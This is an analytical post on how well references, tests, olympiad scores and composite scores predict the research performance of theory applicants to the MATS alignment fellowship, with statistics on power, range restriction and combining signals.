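| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 8.9% | 7.65 | 7.31 |
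| Academic AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 9.7% | 7.18 | 7.67 |
| AI industry | 10.2% | 10.4% | 7.19 | 7.52 |
| Other academic science, engineering or mathematics | 9.7% | 10.6% | 7.90 | 7.38 |

After the correction, a referee from an AI safety organisation is the only kind of referee in the table clearly associated with being ranked more often. But 140 of the 189 ranked applicants didn't have one. Among empirical applicants who reached mentors, having such a referee predicted being ranked with an AUC of 0.57, well below the composite's 0.68.

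The differences in mentor ratings are much less certain. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, which is a guess, the 95% confidence interval for the AI safety gap runs from about −0.1 to +0.8. In a regression on 59 fellows, reviewers' scores explained 18.3% of the variance in ratings, and adding the AI safety flag didn't increase this. This is weaker evidence against the gap than it may seem, because a gap of 0.33 would explain only about 3% of the variance even on its own.

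Fellows with referees from academic machine learning did 0.49 worse than those without. On the same assumption, this gap is only just statistically significant, and MATS compared seven kinds of referee, which makes a chance finding more likely. The two results also overlap, because fellows could name only two referees, and those who named professors had less room for anyone from an AI safety organisation. The trade-off that can make coding scores look useless may also apply to academic credentials.

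MATS recorded where the referees worked but not what they wrote, so these results don't show that professors are poor judges. The nine fellows with referees from other sciences had the highest average rating. This group should include mathematicians, so the result would interest a theory stream if the sample were larger.

### Better candidates, better information or closed networks

People who have worked with an AI safety organisation may simply be better prepared. If so, reviewers would see the same strengths elsewhere in the application, and the flag would add nothing to their scores, as happened in the previous cohort.

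Mentors may also learn more from referees they know. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) examines 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD programme. Referees could place an applicant in the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of their peers, or call them exceptional, and over half the ratings were top 5% or better. Referees who wrote for several applicants were more discriminating, and their ratings tracked test scores more closely. Applicants with such referees were also more likely to get into a top-ten programme. Such an advantage can be partly fair, because readers learn more from referees who don't praise everybody.

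If better information explained the MATS figures, a lukewarm reference from a known researcher should hurt an applicant more than one from a stranger. MATS could check this by scoring what referees write.

The remaining possibility is that mentors prefer people from their own circle. If mentors set a lower bar for these people, we might expect them to do worse once admitted. Fellows with AI safety referees did slightly better, which is mild evidence against favouritism, but a group admitted under a lower bar can still have a higher average. Suppose mentors accept people from their network whom they expect to score at least 6 out of 10, but require at least 7 from everyone else. If half of the connected fellows score 6 and half score 9, they average 7.5, while the others could average 7.3 despite the higher bar. The mentors also gave the ratings, so favouritism could have affected those too.

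Later career success is also an imperfect test of references, because a strong letter can predict success partly by causing it. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, analysed 6,362 letters for 2,227 job candidates. Using the fact that some professors recommend people to top departments more readily than others do, they estimated that stronger letters improved job placements and publications, though professors who write generous letters may also help their students in other ways. Letters for Asian candidates were 30–40% less likely to contain a top recommendation, so any benefit from stronger letters is unevenly shared.

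The simplest explanation of the MATS data is that applicants with AI safety referees are better candidates, but the data can't rule out the other two explanations. MATS could help distinguish them by hiding each referee's name and employer for a random half of applicants. Mentors would still see the referee's answers and how that referee's earlier recommendations turned out, so they would keep most of the useful information. If applicants with AI safety referees lost much of their advantage in that half, mentors had probably been favoring them because of the referee's name or employer.

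Until then, MATS's recommendation to show mentors the AI safety flag more prominently seems unwise, at least for theory. MATS calls the flag the lowest-effort possible sign that someone is in the field. Theory mentors want to know whether an applicant can find a good definition, and the flag hasn't been shown to help with that.

### How well references predict research

Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones (2014), in *A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions*, found that letters were positively but weakly correlated with several kinds of performance. According to NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), letters generally added little to predictions based on test scores and grades. They helped more in predicting whether graduate students finished their degrees, which may depend more on motivation, but the gain was still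 small. Most of the analyses drew on only five or six studies, so the estimates are rough.

Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017) report a more encouraging result in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, a study of 251 PhD students at the University of North Carolina. Each student had been rated on a five-point scale by three referees, usually former research supervisors. The 78 students with the best average ratings wrote an average of 1.92 first-author papers during their PhDs, compared with 1.13 for the 38 with the worst. Test scores, grades, months of research experience and ratings from half-hour interviews didn't distinguish productive students from unproductive ones.

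Hall and colleagues think referees did better because they had watched the applicant do research over time. That would also explain why results for letters in general are weaker, since many come from people who only taught the applicant. But the university had used all of this information to choose its students, and the interviews came last, so range restriction may have hidden more of the interviews' value. The study also measured success by counting papers, all in experimental fields.

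### Questions for a referee

MATS sends referees a form with its own questions, so they don't have to write a letter and their answers are easier to compare. For one track of its longer Residency, MATS also requires referees who have directly supervised or evaluated the applicant's work. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014), a study at one medical school, gives some support for this requirement. Few features of the letters predicted anything, but students whose referee was an employer or supervisor, or called them the best among their peers, were more likely to enter an honour society.

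A form for conceptual applicants could ask:

1. What did you work on with the applicant, for how long, and how often did you talk about it?
2. How many people at a similar stage have you worked with as closely? Where would the applicant come among them for finding good questions, and where for answering them?
3. Describe one idea that was the applicant's own. How would the project have turned out without it?
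4. Describe an idea of theirs that failed. Who noticed, and what did the applicant do next?
5. Has the applicant changed your mind about something in your own field? How?
6. If you had stopped meeting them for a month, what would have happened to the project?
7. What kind of project would you not give them?

In the second question, referees rank the applicant within a group of known size instead of ticking "top 5%", which they do too freely. They give separate rankings for solving problems and choosing them, because a single overall mark can't distinguish the two strengths. The sixth question is about independence, and the last lets a friendly referee mention a weakness without seeming to condemn the applicant.

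Compare two invented answers to the fourth question. One referee writes that the applicant is resilient and takes criticism extremely well. Another writes:

> They wanted to define a system's goal as whatever it would do with unlimited time. I pointed out that some programs never settle on an answer. Two days later they showed me that every definition of that form had the same problem, and we dropped the chapter.

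The second answer describes a real event that an interviewer can ask the applicant about. It is also good evidence of conceptual ability, even though the project lost a chapter.

NeoAcademic advises giving each letter a number and averaging it with the other scores, because readers who rely on overall impressions tend to waste the information in the letters. A theory stream could have two people mark the answers to questions 3 to 5 without seeing the referee's name. With 20 finalists, two referees each and ten minutes a form, the two markers would spend about 13 hours in total between them. A mentor might then phone any referees who gave vague answers, because some good supervisors write badly about people.

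### Strong applicants with no contacts

In economics, relying on well-known referees worked much better for identifying strong applicants educated in the United States than those educated abroad. In *The Search for Economics Talent*, Grove and Wu followed 344 people who had applied to a top-five PhD programme in 1989. Among those who finished a PhD, having a prominent referee raised the chance of publishing at least one article by 23 percentage points, whatever the letter contained. Of the people who published in the four leading journals, 80% of those educated in the United States had applied with a prominent or active researcher as a referee, but only 20% of those educated abroad had. These percentages are rough because only a few dozen people published in those journals, but a committee that insisted on a well-known referee would have missed most of the best applicants educated abroad.

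MATS advises applicants to build credible references by publishing work and joining programmes such as PIBBSS or SPAR. This is good advice for someone with a spare year, but these programmes also have limited places. A fellowship can itself help by stating that a thesis supervisor in topology or philosophy is as welcome a referee as an alignment researcher, provided they have seen the applicant work. It can also pay for referrals from lecturers in mathematics and philosophy departments, since people in the field will mostly refer people they already know.

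When referees can't say much about an applicant, a mentor can get a little direct experience of how the applicant thinks. The mentor might send each of 20 applicants an open question and reply to three rounds of their ideas over two weeks. At 20 minutes a reply, this takes 20 hours, much less than a full trial. It also suits people who think slowly, though the mentor would need a short call with each applicant at the end to check that the ideas didn't come from an AI model.

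Reapplying is another route to admission. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants for summer 2026 and 6.2% of first-timers. Among empirical applicants who reached mentors, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. MATS concludes that mentors didn't see the two groups very differently, but the gap in percentage points was larger in this group. Returning applicants and first-timers had almost the same average composite at that stage (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors were probably responding to something else, perhaps newer work or contacts made in the meantime. Rejected applicants who have made no progress may also be less likely to reapply. A programme could help people who narrowly missed a place by telling them what evidence they lacked, especially if they lacked only a referee who had seen them do research.

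Applicants without contacts may also gain more from a place. In MATS's opt-in alumni survey, former fellows credited the programme's professional connections and its effect on their CVs more often than the skills it taught them. If two applicants look equally good, this is a reason to choose the one who doesn't already know people in the field.

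## Whether the signals predict theoretical output as well as empirical output

Nobody seems to have published data that would settle this for an alignment fellowship. The MATS results on performance pool theorists with empirical researchers. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists eight analyses covering several cohorts, including analyses of what predicts mentors' ratings and publications, but none separates the two kinds of fellow. The summer 2026 data record which tracks applicants selected, but mentors hadn't yet rated anyone in that cohort.

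The pooled figures mostly describe empirical fellows. Suppose that 15% of fellows are theorists, and that a test has a correlation of 0.3 with mentors' ratings among the other 85%. If the two groups have similar averages and spreads, the pooled correlation would still be about 0.26 if the correlation among theorists were zero, and about 0.21 if it were −0.3. An analyst who saw only the pooled figure would have no reason to suspect either problem.

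MATS knows which stream each fellow joined, so it could separate the ratings of theoretical and empirical fellows, but the theory group would be small. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covered 179 fellows from three cohorts. If 15% of them were theorists, that group would have about 27 people, and an observed correlation of 0.3 in a group that size has a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.61. The human reviewers' marks, the best signal so far, exist for only two of the three cohorts, which would leave about 18 theorists.

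### How theory mentors ordered their lists

Theory mentors' rankings of applicants provide some indirect evidence. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports the Spearman correlation between applicants' composite scores and the stream's ranking of them for each of the 25 streams that ranked at least five people. A positive correlation means that applicants with higher composites tended to be ranked nearer the top. Four of the 25 streams have a strong theoretical side.

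| Stream | People ranked | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Research Center | 6 | −0.52 | −0.94 to 0.50 |
| Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland | 5 | 0.00 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| Abram Demski | 13 | +0.15 | −0.44 to 0.65 |
| Richard Ngo | 13 | +0.25 | −0.35 to 0.70 |

The Alignment Research Center's correlation of −0.52 comes from only six people, too few to conclude that the Center wants nearly the opposite of what the composite measures. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.94 to 0.50, which includes the correlations for the other three streams and the median of 0.20 for all 25 streams. The usual method for calculating the interval converts the correlation to a scale on which errors are roughly normal, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts back. Here −0.52 becomes −0.58 and the margin is 1.13, which gives a range from −1.71 to 0.56 before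 converting back.

The combined correlation is about 0.09 for the four theory streams (interval −0.29 to 0.45) and about 0.20 for the other 21 streams (interval 0.01 to 0.37). The intervals overlap, so theory mentors may care less about the composite than other mentors do, or they may care about it equally.

MATS concludes that streams vary substantially in how closely they follow the composite, and asks whether those with negative correlations have found something it misses or are ranking idiosyncratically. Chance is a third possibility, and probably the best explanation. If all 25 streams had the same true correlation of about 0.18, lists this short would produce roughly as much spread as MATS found. (The standard test statistic for differences between the streams is about 25, and it would average 24 if there were none.)

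These correlations would be hard to interpret even with longer lists. They cover only people the stream already wanted, so they can't show whether a low composite kept someone off the list.

For 19 of the 25 streams, MATS also reports which single mark best matched the stream's ranking. For Ngo's stream it was mathematics, with a correlation of 0.67. MATS took the strongest of five marks in each stream rather than picking one in advance, so some of these correlations will be high by luck, and Ngo's may be one of them. MATS reports no such figure for the other three theory streams.

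### Which marks mattered in each research area

Larger groups of streams give clearer results. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* put the streams that accept empirical applicants into groups by research area. For each large group, it used a regression to estimate how strongly five marks predicted whether at least one of the group's streams would rank an applicant.

| Mark | Interpretability (8 streams) | Dangerous capabilities (11 streams) | Control and oversight (13 streams) |
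| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research skills × relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally, and control researchers look for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Each number is the change in the log odds of being ranked when that mark rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. For interpretability, a one standard deviation rise in the mathematics mark multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which would raise a 5% chance of being ranked to about 14%. For the control streams, the same rise would raise a 5% chance to just under 6%.

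In its commentary, MATS says that control streams weight mathematics "strongly negative". The weight in the table is a small positive number, which is consistent with the summary in MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* that these streams value software engineering and soft skills. The mistake could lead a mathematician to avoid control streams for no reason.

MATS gives no margins of error. Only about half the applicants had all five marks, so each regression probably included 20 to 30 people who were ranked, which suggests margins of about ±0.5. In mathematics, the difference between interpretability and the other two areas is too large to be explained by errors of that size, but most of the smaller differences in the table could be.

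Interpretability is arguably the empirical area closest to theory, since the Alignment Research Center also wants to explain how networks work. If mathematics matters this much to experimenters who study networks, it presumably matters at least as much to mentors who prove theorems about them. But MATS didn't run the regression for theory streams. It could now, because the four streams above made 37 rankings between them, close to the 41 people the interpretability streams ranked. The result would still show only what mentors look for.

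### Olympiad problems and later research

Mathematics has much better data on whether solving set problems predicts later theoretical research. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

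Agarwal and Gaule found that, after controlling for year and country, each extra point a contestant scored was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a PhD in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A contestant who scored 11 points more than another would be 11 percentage points more likely to have a mathematics PhD, with about a third more publications and nearly 60% more citations. This is impressive because the range of ability was narrow: all the contestants were already among the best young problem-solvers in their countries.

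On the scale used for the other signals, the olympiad score has a correlation of roughly 0.27 with getting a PhD in mathematics, but only about 0.1 with being invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a major honour that 1% of contestants achieved. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with PhDs from the top ten mathematics departments. The correlation with winning one can still be low, because only about 0.2% of all contestants did, and a score can greatly raise the odds of a very rare success without predicting much about how most high scorers will do.

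Some of the link between score and output arises because higher scorers were more likely to stay in mathematics. About 78% of contestants never took a PhD in it, and people who left the field usually published nothing there. A fellowship gains little from predicting who will choose research, since its applicants have already chosen it. But Agarwal and Gaule also found that medallists with a PhD in mathematics published more and were cited more than other PhD graduates, even those from the top departments, so the score predicts more than career choice. The medal itself doesn't seem to help, because contestants who narrowly earned a higher medal were no more likely to get a PhD than those who narrowly missed it.

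This evidence should carry over fairly well to a stream where the mentor supplies a precise question and the fellow tries to prove something, but less well to conceptual work such as deciding what "trust" between two learning algorithms should mean. Agarwal and Gaule point out that research also involves conceptualisation and generating hypotheses, and that contestants know every olympiad problem has a solution. Most published mathematics also builds on accepted definitions, so the research in this study resembled the olympiad more than conceptual alignment work does. AI may also have weakened the link between olympiad performance and research output, since these contestants later wrote their proofs without it.

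Points on the hardest olympiad problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones, probably because many contestants could solve the easy ones. A theory stream that sets supervised proof problems should therefore prefer two hard problems to ten routine ones. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They may have trained harder for the olympiad, but they may also have had worse universities and less money. If worse opportunities explain the gap, a fellowship that relies on publication records will underrate applicants from these countries, and a hard problem gives them a better chance to show their ability.

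### Comparing mathematics with laboratory sciences

Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) come closest to comparing theoretical with experimental work in *Finding Young Einsteins*, which compares five olympiads. They checked which former contestants had won any of 126 major science prizes between 2010 and 2023, and whether the top 100 scorers in each olympiad in 2000 had earned a PhD.

| Olympiad | Top scorers with a PhD | Prizes won by former contestants |
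| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 65% | about 88 |
| Informatics | 46% | 10 |
| Physics | 66% | 9 |
| Chemistry | 66% | 1 |
| Biology | 48% | 0 |

Mathematics medallists won prizes at about thirty times the rate of graduates of ten leading universities, and informatics medallists at about ten times. Chemistry medallists were as likely as mathematics medallists to become researchers, but hardly any won a prize. In a later version, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) report that 3% of mathematics gold medallists win a major prize, compared with about 1.8% in the earlier version.

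Experimental success may depend more on equipment, funding and luck. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this because mathematics contestants also won 11 prizes in other fields. They suggest that mathematics problems may measure abilities that matter across science, or that the mathematics olympiad draws on a larger pool of talent. The tests also differ a lot. The theory half of the biology olympiad has about 100 questions on topics from cell biology to ecology, which must reward knowledge more than the mathematics problems do.

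Age could explain part of the gap for biology. Its olympiad began in 1990 and contestants must be under 20, so the oldest were in their early fifties by 2023, and many scientists win major prizes later than that. But age would not explain why chemistry, whose olympiad began in 1968, has one prize while informatics, whose olympiad began in 1989, has ten.

Theoretical ability may even be easier to predict than experimental ability when problems are precise and experts can recognise the outcomes. These results don't support the idea that it is always harder to spot. Ability in conceptual alignment research seems hard to predict because no set problem covers part of the work.

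### Graduate admissions tests by field

Many American graduate schools have used the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which include general tests of verbal and quantitative reasoning and separate tests of subject knowledge. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) combined results for 82,659 students. One outcome was academic staff's ratings of students' research, professional work or overall performance, which are similar to a mentor's ratings at MATS. The table gives correlations corrected for range restriction and noise in the ratings.

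| Field | Verbal test | Quantitative test | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanities | 0.72 | 0.58 | 311 |
| Social sciences | 0.37 | 0.38 | about 1,970 |
| Life sciences | 0.42 | 0.41 | 854 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 0.42 | 0.63 | 508 |

The verbal test predicted best in the humanities, and the quantitative test predicted best in mathematics and the physical sciences, as expected if tests predict better when they resemble the work. The figures look encouraging for theory, which needs both skills, but every row except social sciences comes from only four studies, and the corrections raised the two highest correlations from 0.41 to 0.72 and from 0.34 to 0.63. The last row also mixes mathematicians with chemists and engineers.

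*The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes* (2023), a more recent review, found no such pattern. It combined 1,659 results from 201 studies and found an average correlation of 0.18. Averages for different fields ranged from 0.11 to 0.22, a spread no larger than chance would explain. But these averages mix grades, degree completion and other outcomes, so they could hide a difference that appears only in ratings of research. Only 48 of the results came from the humanities.

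For research itself, Kuncel and colleagues give no breakdown by field. How much students published had a correlation of 0.11 with the quantitative test and 0.21 with the subject tests. For citations, the figures were 0.23 and 0.24, all from a 1966 study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships.

MATS's 20-minute reasoning test is closer to the GRE's general tests than to its subject tests. If it predicted research output as well as the GRE's quantitative test predicted publications, admitting the top tenth of applicants on it alone would raise average output by 0.19 standard deviations. Selecting the same way on a subject test with a correlation of 0.21 would raise it by 0.37. For a theory stream, a test of university-level mathematics therefore looks like a better choice than a general reasoning test, though neither requires applicants to come up with a definition.

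### Doctors who train as researchers

*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025), the medical study mentioned earlier, found that no application metric predicted performance or later careers. This looks like the strongest evidence that such metrics are useless. The study used national data on 4,659 alumni of programmes that combine medical training with a PhD, plus fuller records for 593 graduates of two universities. The metrics included grades, medical admission test scores and, at the two universities, the admissions committee's overall score.

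Samples this large would easily reveal a correlation of 0.2. Range restriction probably explains part of the result, and the choice of outcomes may explain a lot of the rest. Brass and colleagues looked at how long students took to finish, whether they dropped out, where they later worked and whether they spent at least half their time on research. An excellent scientist who moves to a hospital for the pay or the hours counts as a failure by the last two measures. At the two universities, even publications during the PhD did not predict where people later worked.

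The study is therefore better evidence about who stays in research than about who is good at it. It gives a fellowship reason to doubt that test scores predict which fellows will still be working on alignment in ten years. It is much weaker evidence about whether a test can identify good theorists, especially because biomedical research is mostly experimental.

### The study that is missing

To find out whether a signal works for theorists, a fellowship would need more of them than any one MATS cohort contains. The number of people needed to detect a correlation r with 80% power (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the correlation is real) is approximately

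n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))² + 3,

where atanh is the conversion used earlier for confidence intervals. For r = 0.3, atanh(r) is 0.31 and n is 85. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 36 offers to people who had ticked Theory in summer 2026, so 85 fellows would take three cohorts. If only half of those 36 actually joined theory streams, it would take five.

Noise in the outcome raises the number of fellows needed to detect a correlation. If three experts rate each fellow's writing and their average rating has a reliability of 0.67, as assumed earlier, a true correlation of 0.3 will show up as about 0.24, and detecting it takes 129 fellows.

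Showing that a signal predicts theoretical work less well than empirical work is harder than testing whether it predicts theoretical work at all, because both correlations are uncertain. If the observed correlations were 0.3 for empirical researchers and 0 for theorists, detecting the difference would take about 167 people in each group, or about 106 theorists if there were 400 empirical researchers to compare them with. If the correlations were 0.3 and 0.15, it would take about 630 people in each group. No fellowship will have that many theorists soon, so MATS, PIBBSS, Iliad and Dovetail would have to give some of the same tests and share the results.

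MATS could begin with its alumni. Its publication tracker has 584 entries, and if 15% are theorists, that makes about 88 people. MATS could ask experts to rate these theorists' best writing, then compare the ratings with their original applications. This would show how well publication records, mathematical background and, for some cohorts, reviewers' marks predict the quality of theoretical work. It couldn't evaluate a conceptual work test, because the alumni never took one, but it would produce an answer within months.

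#### What to record

For new cohorts, the programme should record which stream ranked or admitted each person, not just the tracks they ticked. It should keep each marker's marks for the work test, interview and proposal separate, because a single combined score would not show which part predicted output. It should also keep the referees' answers and the rules on AI that applied at the time.

Fellowships should hide the marks for at least one test from mentors. If mentors see them, the marks will influence whom they admit and perhaps how they later rate the fellows, so the test will seem more predictive than it is. Hiding the marks also lets in some applicants with low scores, which reduces range restriction.

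At the end of the fellowship, two people who don't know the test results should read each fellow's final write-up and classify its main product as conceptual or empirical. A fellow who joined a theory stream but spent ten weeks running experiments belongs in the empirical group.

#### Rating the output

Blind ratings by three outside experts, as described earlier, would work here if experts also rated the empirical fellows' work in the same way and analysts measured how well the experts agree in each area. Suppose a test has a true correlation of 0.4 with quality in both areas, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings is 0.4 for theory and 0.6 for empirical work. With one expert per piece, the test would appear to correlate at 0.25 for theory and 0.31 for empirical work, although it works equally well for both. Analysts can correct for this by dividing each observed correlation by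 the square root of the ratings' reliability.

The other addition is to mix a few pieces from earlier cohorts into each new batch. The study will run for years and some experts will leave, so the programme needs a way to notice if their replacements mark more harshly.

#### Following rejected applicants

Following rejected applicants would reduce range restriction and also shorten the study. In summer 2026, 229 Theory applicants reached mentors and 193 received no offer. If 96 of those 193 sent in a piece of writing two years later, they and the 36 applicants with offers would give the programme enough people from a single round. This allows for analysing the two groups separately and combining the results, as described earlier.

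Getting half of them to reply would be difficult. The application form could ask for permission to contact people later and to look up their public work, and a payment of $200 would probably help. For those who don't reply, staff could search for papers and forum posts, as long as they search equally hard for fellows who don't reply. Staff should also compare the original test marks of people who replied with those of people who didn't. If most of the low scorers are missing, the sample will have the same narrow range that the study was meant to avoid.

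Assuming the same reading time and pay as before, having three experts rate all 132 people would cost about $119,000. The payments would bring the total to about $138,000, which is less than the $200,800 estimated for one five-week trial with 32 participants.

The programme should choose one main signal before any ratings arrive. If analysts test six independent, useless signals at the usual 5% level, they have about a 26% chance of finding at least one that appears to work, and a fellowship might then use that signal to select theorists for years.

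## Combining the signals and deciding whom to admit

No signal so far is strong enough to pick four theorists out of 200 applicants on its own, so a programme has to combine several. A standard formula from personnel psychology gives the benefit of selecting people on a score instead of at random:

expected gain = validity × selection intensity × spread of ability

Validity is the correlation between the score and later performance. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the admitted applicants' average score is above the pool's average. The spread is the standard deviation of performance across the pool.

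In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.2% of the people who ticked Theory. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 5.2% begins 1.63 standard deviations above the average, where the curve has a height of 0.106. Dividing that height by the share selected gives the intensity, 0.106/0.052 = 2.05. The chosen people would perform about 0.4 standard deviations better than a random draw if the validity were 0.2, and about 1.0 better if it were 0.5.

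Doubling the number of applicants for the same places would raise the intensity only to 2.32. Raising validity from 0.30 to 0.34 would help as much.

Cabrera and Raju's *Utility Analysis* gives a fuller version of the formula that puts a money value on performance and subtracts the cost of testing. It also notes that the formula assumes a programme takes people strictly from the top of its list, whereas top applicants sometimes decline. With four places and 200 applicants, the intensity is 2.42. If half of those offered places decline, the programme ends up with four of its top eight, and the intensity falls to about 2.15.

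### When a few people produce most of the value

A gain of one standard deviation could be worth very little or a great deal, depending on how unequal researchers' output is. The table shows the average output of the top 5.2% by test score, as a multiple of the whole pool's average. In the unequal case, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve and the best 1% of people produce 20% of the total.

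| Spread of output | Validity 0.2 | Validity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow (standard deviation is 20% of the average) | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Unequal (best 1% produce 20%) | 1.8 | 3.7 |

The better test raises output by about a tenth in the narrow case and doubles it in the unequal case. This is why *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, recommends investing heavily in advertising and selection when output is heavy-tailed (dominated by a few people) and partly predictable, as the charity thinks research is.

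Because test scores only partly predict performance, the 1% of people with the best scores produce much less than the best 1% of people, who produce 20% of the output in this example. The top scorers produce only 6% of it if the test's validity is 0.5, and 2% if it is 0.2. A comment on *How much does performance differ between people* adds that a distribution can be mathematically heavy-tailed without the top 1% accounting for much of the total. Nobody has measured either of these for conceptual alignment research.

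Unequal output also changes whom to prefer. *My notes on searching for outliers* recommends filtering for "maybe amazing" instead of "probably good". Suppose selectors expect one applicant to be 1 standard deviation above average, give or take 0.5, and another to be 0.8 above, give or take 1. If output is as unequal as in the table, the second applicant's expected output is about 70% higher, because they have a much better chance of being exceptional. If output varied much less between people, the first applicant would be the better choice. This reasoning requires real uncertainty about how good the applicant is, and a confusing essay is not in itself evidence that its author might be exceptional.

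### What MATS found when it combined signals

Averaging several weak signals can make a fairly good one. If k signals each have validity r and any two of them correlate at c, their average has a validity of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

Four signals that each have a validity of 0.3 and correlate at 0.3 with one another have a combined validity of 0.44. But adding a useless signal lowers validity. For example, averaging a signal of validity 0.4 with pure noise reduces the validity to 0.28.

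MATS gained little from combining its own signals. Refitting the composite's weights raised its AUC by only 0.04. The best single addition in MATS's data was the first part of the research-taste test, which raised the AUC by 0.05 (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.10).

MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* tried a simpler approach, counting how many of five signals put an applicant above the median: the composite, the coding test, the risk-ranking question, the research-taste test and the number of AI safety activities.

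| Signals above the median | Applicants | Ranked by a stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91 | 9% |
| 1 | 195 | 9% |
| 2 | 246 | 17% |
| 3 | 161 | 22% |
| 4 | 74 | 36% |
| 5 | 24 | 67% |

The count had an AUC of 0.680, barely above the 0.678 for the composite alone, despite the impressive result in the last row. The count also partly reflects who took the tests, because a missing score couldn't add to it. Mentors ranked 26% of people who took the research-taste test and only 11% of those who didn't, and nobody could reach a count of five without taking it.

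MATS's figures don't support its conclusion that the composite is the strong predictor when signals disagree. Mentors ranked 16.5% of applicants who scored above the median on the composite but on at most one other signal, compared with 18.2% of those who scored below the median on the composite but above it on at least two other signals.

Performance was also hard to predict. MATS compared human reviewers' marks with a language model's skill counts as predictors of mentors' ratings in two cohorts. Together, they explained 20% and 21% of the variance. After correcting for the number of predictors, those figures fall to about 13% and 10%, no better than the human marks alone.

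Even with percentages this low, a programme can choose a much better group than chance would, despite making many mistakes about individuals. MATS calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy", but 12% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which would give a gain of 0.7 standard deviations at a 5.2% offer rate.

The flat results also mean that a theory stream needn't worry much about exact weights, which matter less than the choice of signals. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) explains that equal weights often do almost as well as fitted ones, especially with fewer than about 200 people to fit them on. The exception is when one signal is much better than the rest, because equal weighting lets the weaker ones dilute it.

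### Why steady mentor ratings are weak evidence

Average mentor ratings at MATS stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, even though MATS added some central review for the ninth. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* infers that the applicant pool probably limits quality more than the rubric does, and advises against expecting much from a new selection process.

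A real improvement in selection would be hard to see in these averages. Suppose central review had raised validity from 0.3 to 0.4, which would be a big success. At a selection intensity of 2.05, average performance would rise by 0.2 standard deviations. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.1, judging by their quartiles, so the average rating would rise by about 0.2 points, which is less than the 0.3-point margin of error for comparing two cohorts of about 100 fellows.

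Mentors' average rating of fellows rose from 7.16 to 7.52 when central review began, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% to 40%. The increase in the average is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation (the interval for the increase runs from about 0.05 to 0.67). Selection may have improved, or a different set of mentors may have rated more generously.

The applicants also changed. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a slow drift towards applicants with fewer formal credentials, but its table shows the share with doctorates rising from 20% to 28% over these four cohorts. If better-qualified people were applying, selection might even have got worse while ratings stayed steady. Mentors may also compare fellows with others they have supervised, which would keep the average rating near 7 however good the fellows became.

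### Formulas, mentors and lotteries

A single global score takes little work to produce, is consistent and is easy to explain. It suits a programme that needs to cut 2,000 applications to a few hundred, as long as most applicants want similar work. It disadvantages theorists most, because MATS's composite gives mathematics so little weight.

Using a separate score for each research area fixes this. MATS's regression for interpretability streams had an AUC of 0.84, and its regression for control streams had an AUC of 0.75. Both figures are too high, because MATS tested each regression on the people it was fitted to. There are too few theorists to fit a separate formula for them, but exact weights matter little, so a mentor could drop engineering from the score and weight the remaining marks equally.

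Many mentors would rather choose freely, but expert judgement tends to predict performance less well than a formula does. Mentors know what the problem needs, and they have to work with the person for months. They may also notice something that no rubric covers, which could be why the theory streams' lists followed the composite so loosely. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared formulas with experts who had at least as much information. The formulas' predictions correlated at 0.44 with job performance and the experts' at 0.28. Experts tend to weigh the same evidence differently from one candidate to the next, and the insights they add rarely make up for this inconsistency.

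For academic outcomes other than grades, such as faculty evaluations and finishing a degree, the figures were 0.47 and 0.46. This is the comparison closest to a theory fellowship, but it averages three small studies that disagree. In one, faculty ratings predicted better than the formula (0.74 to 0.54). In another, the formula predicted better than an admissions committee (0.40 to 0.19). Theory mentors may be better at combining signals than most experts, but it would be unwise to assume so.

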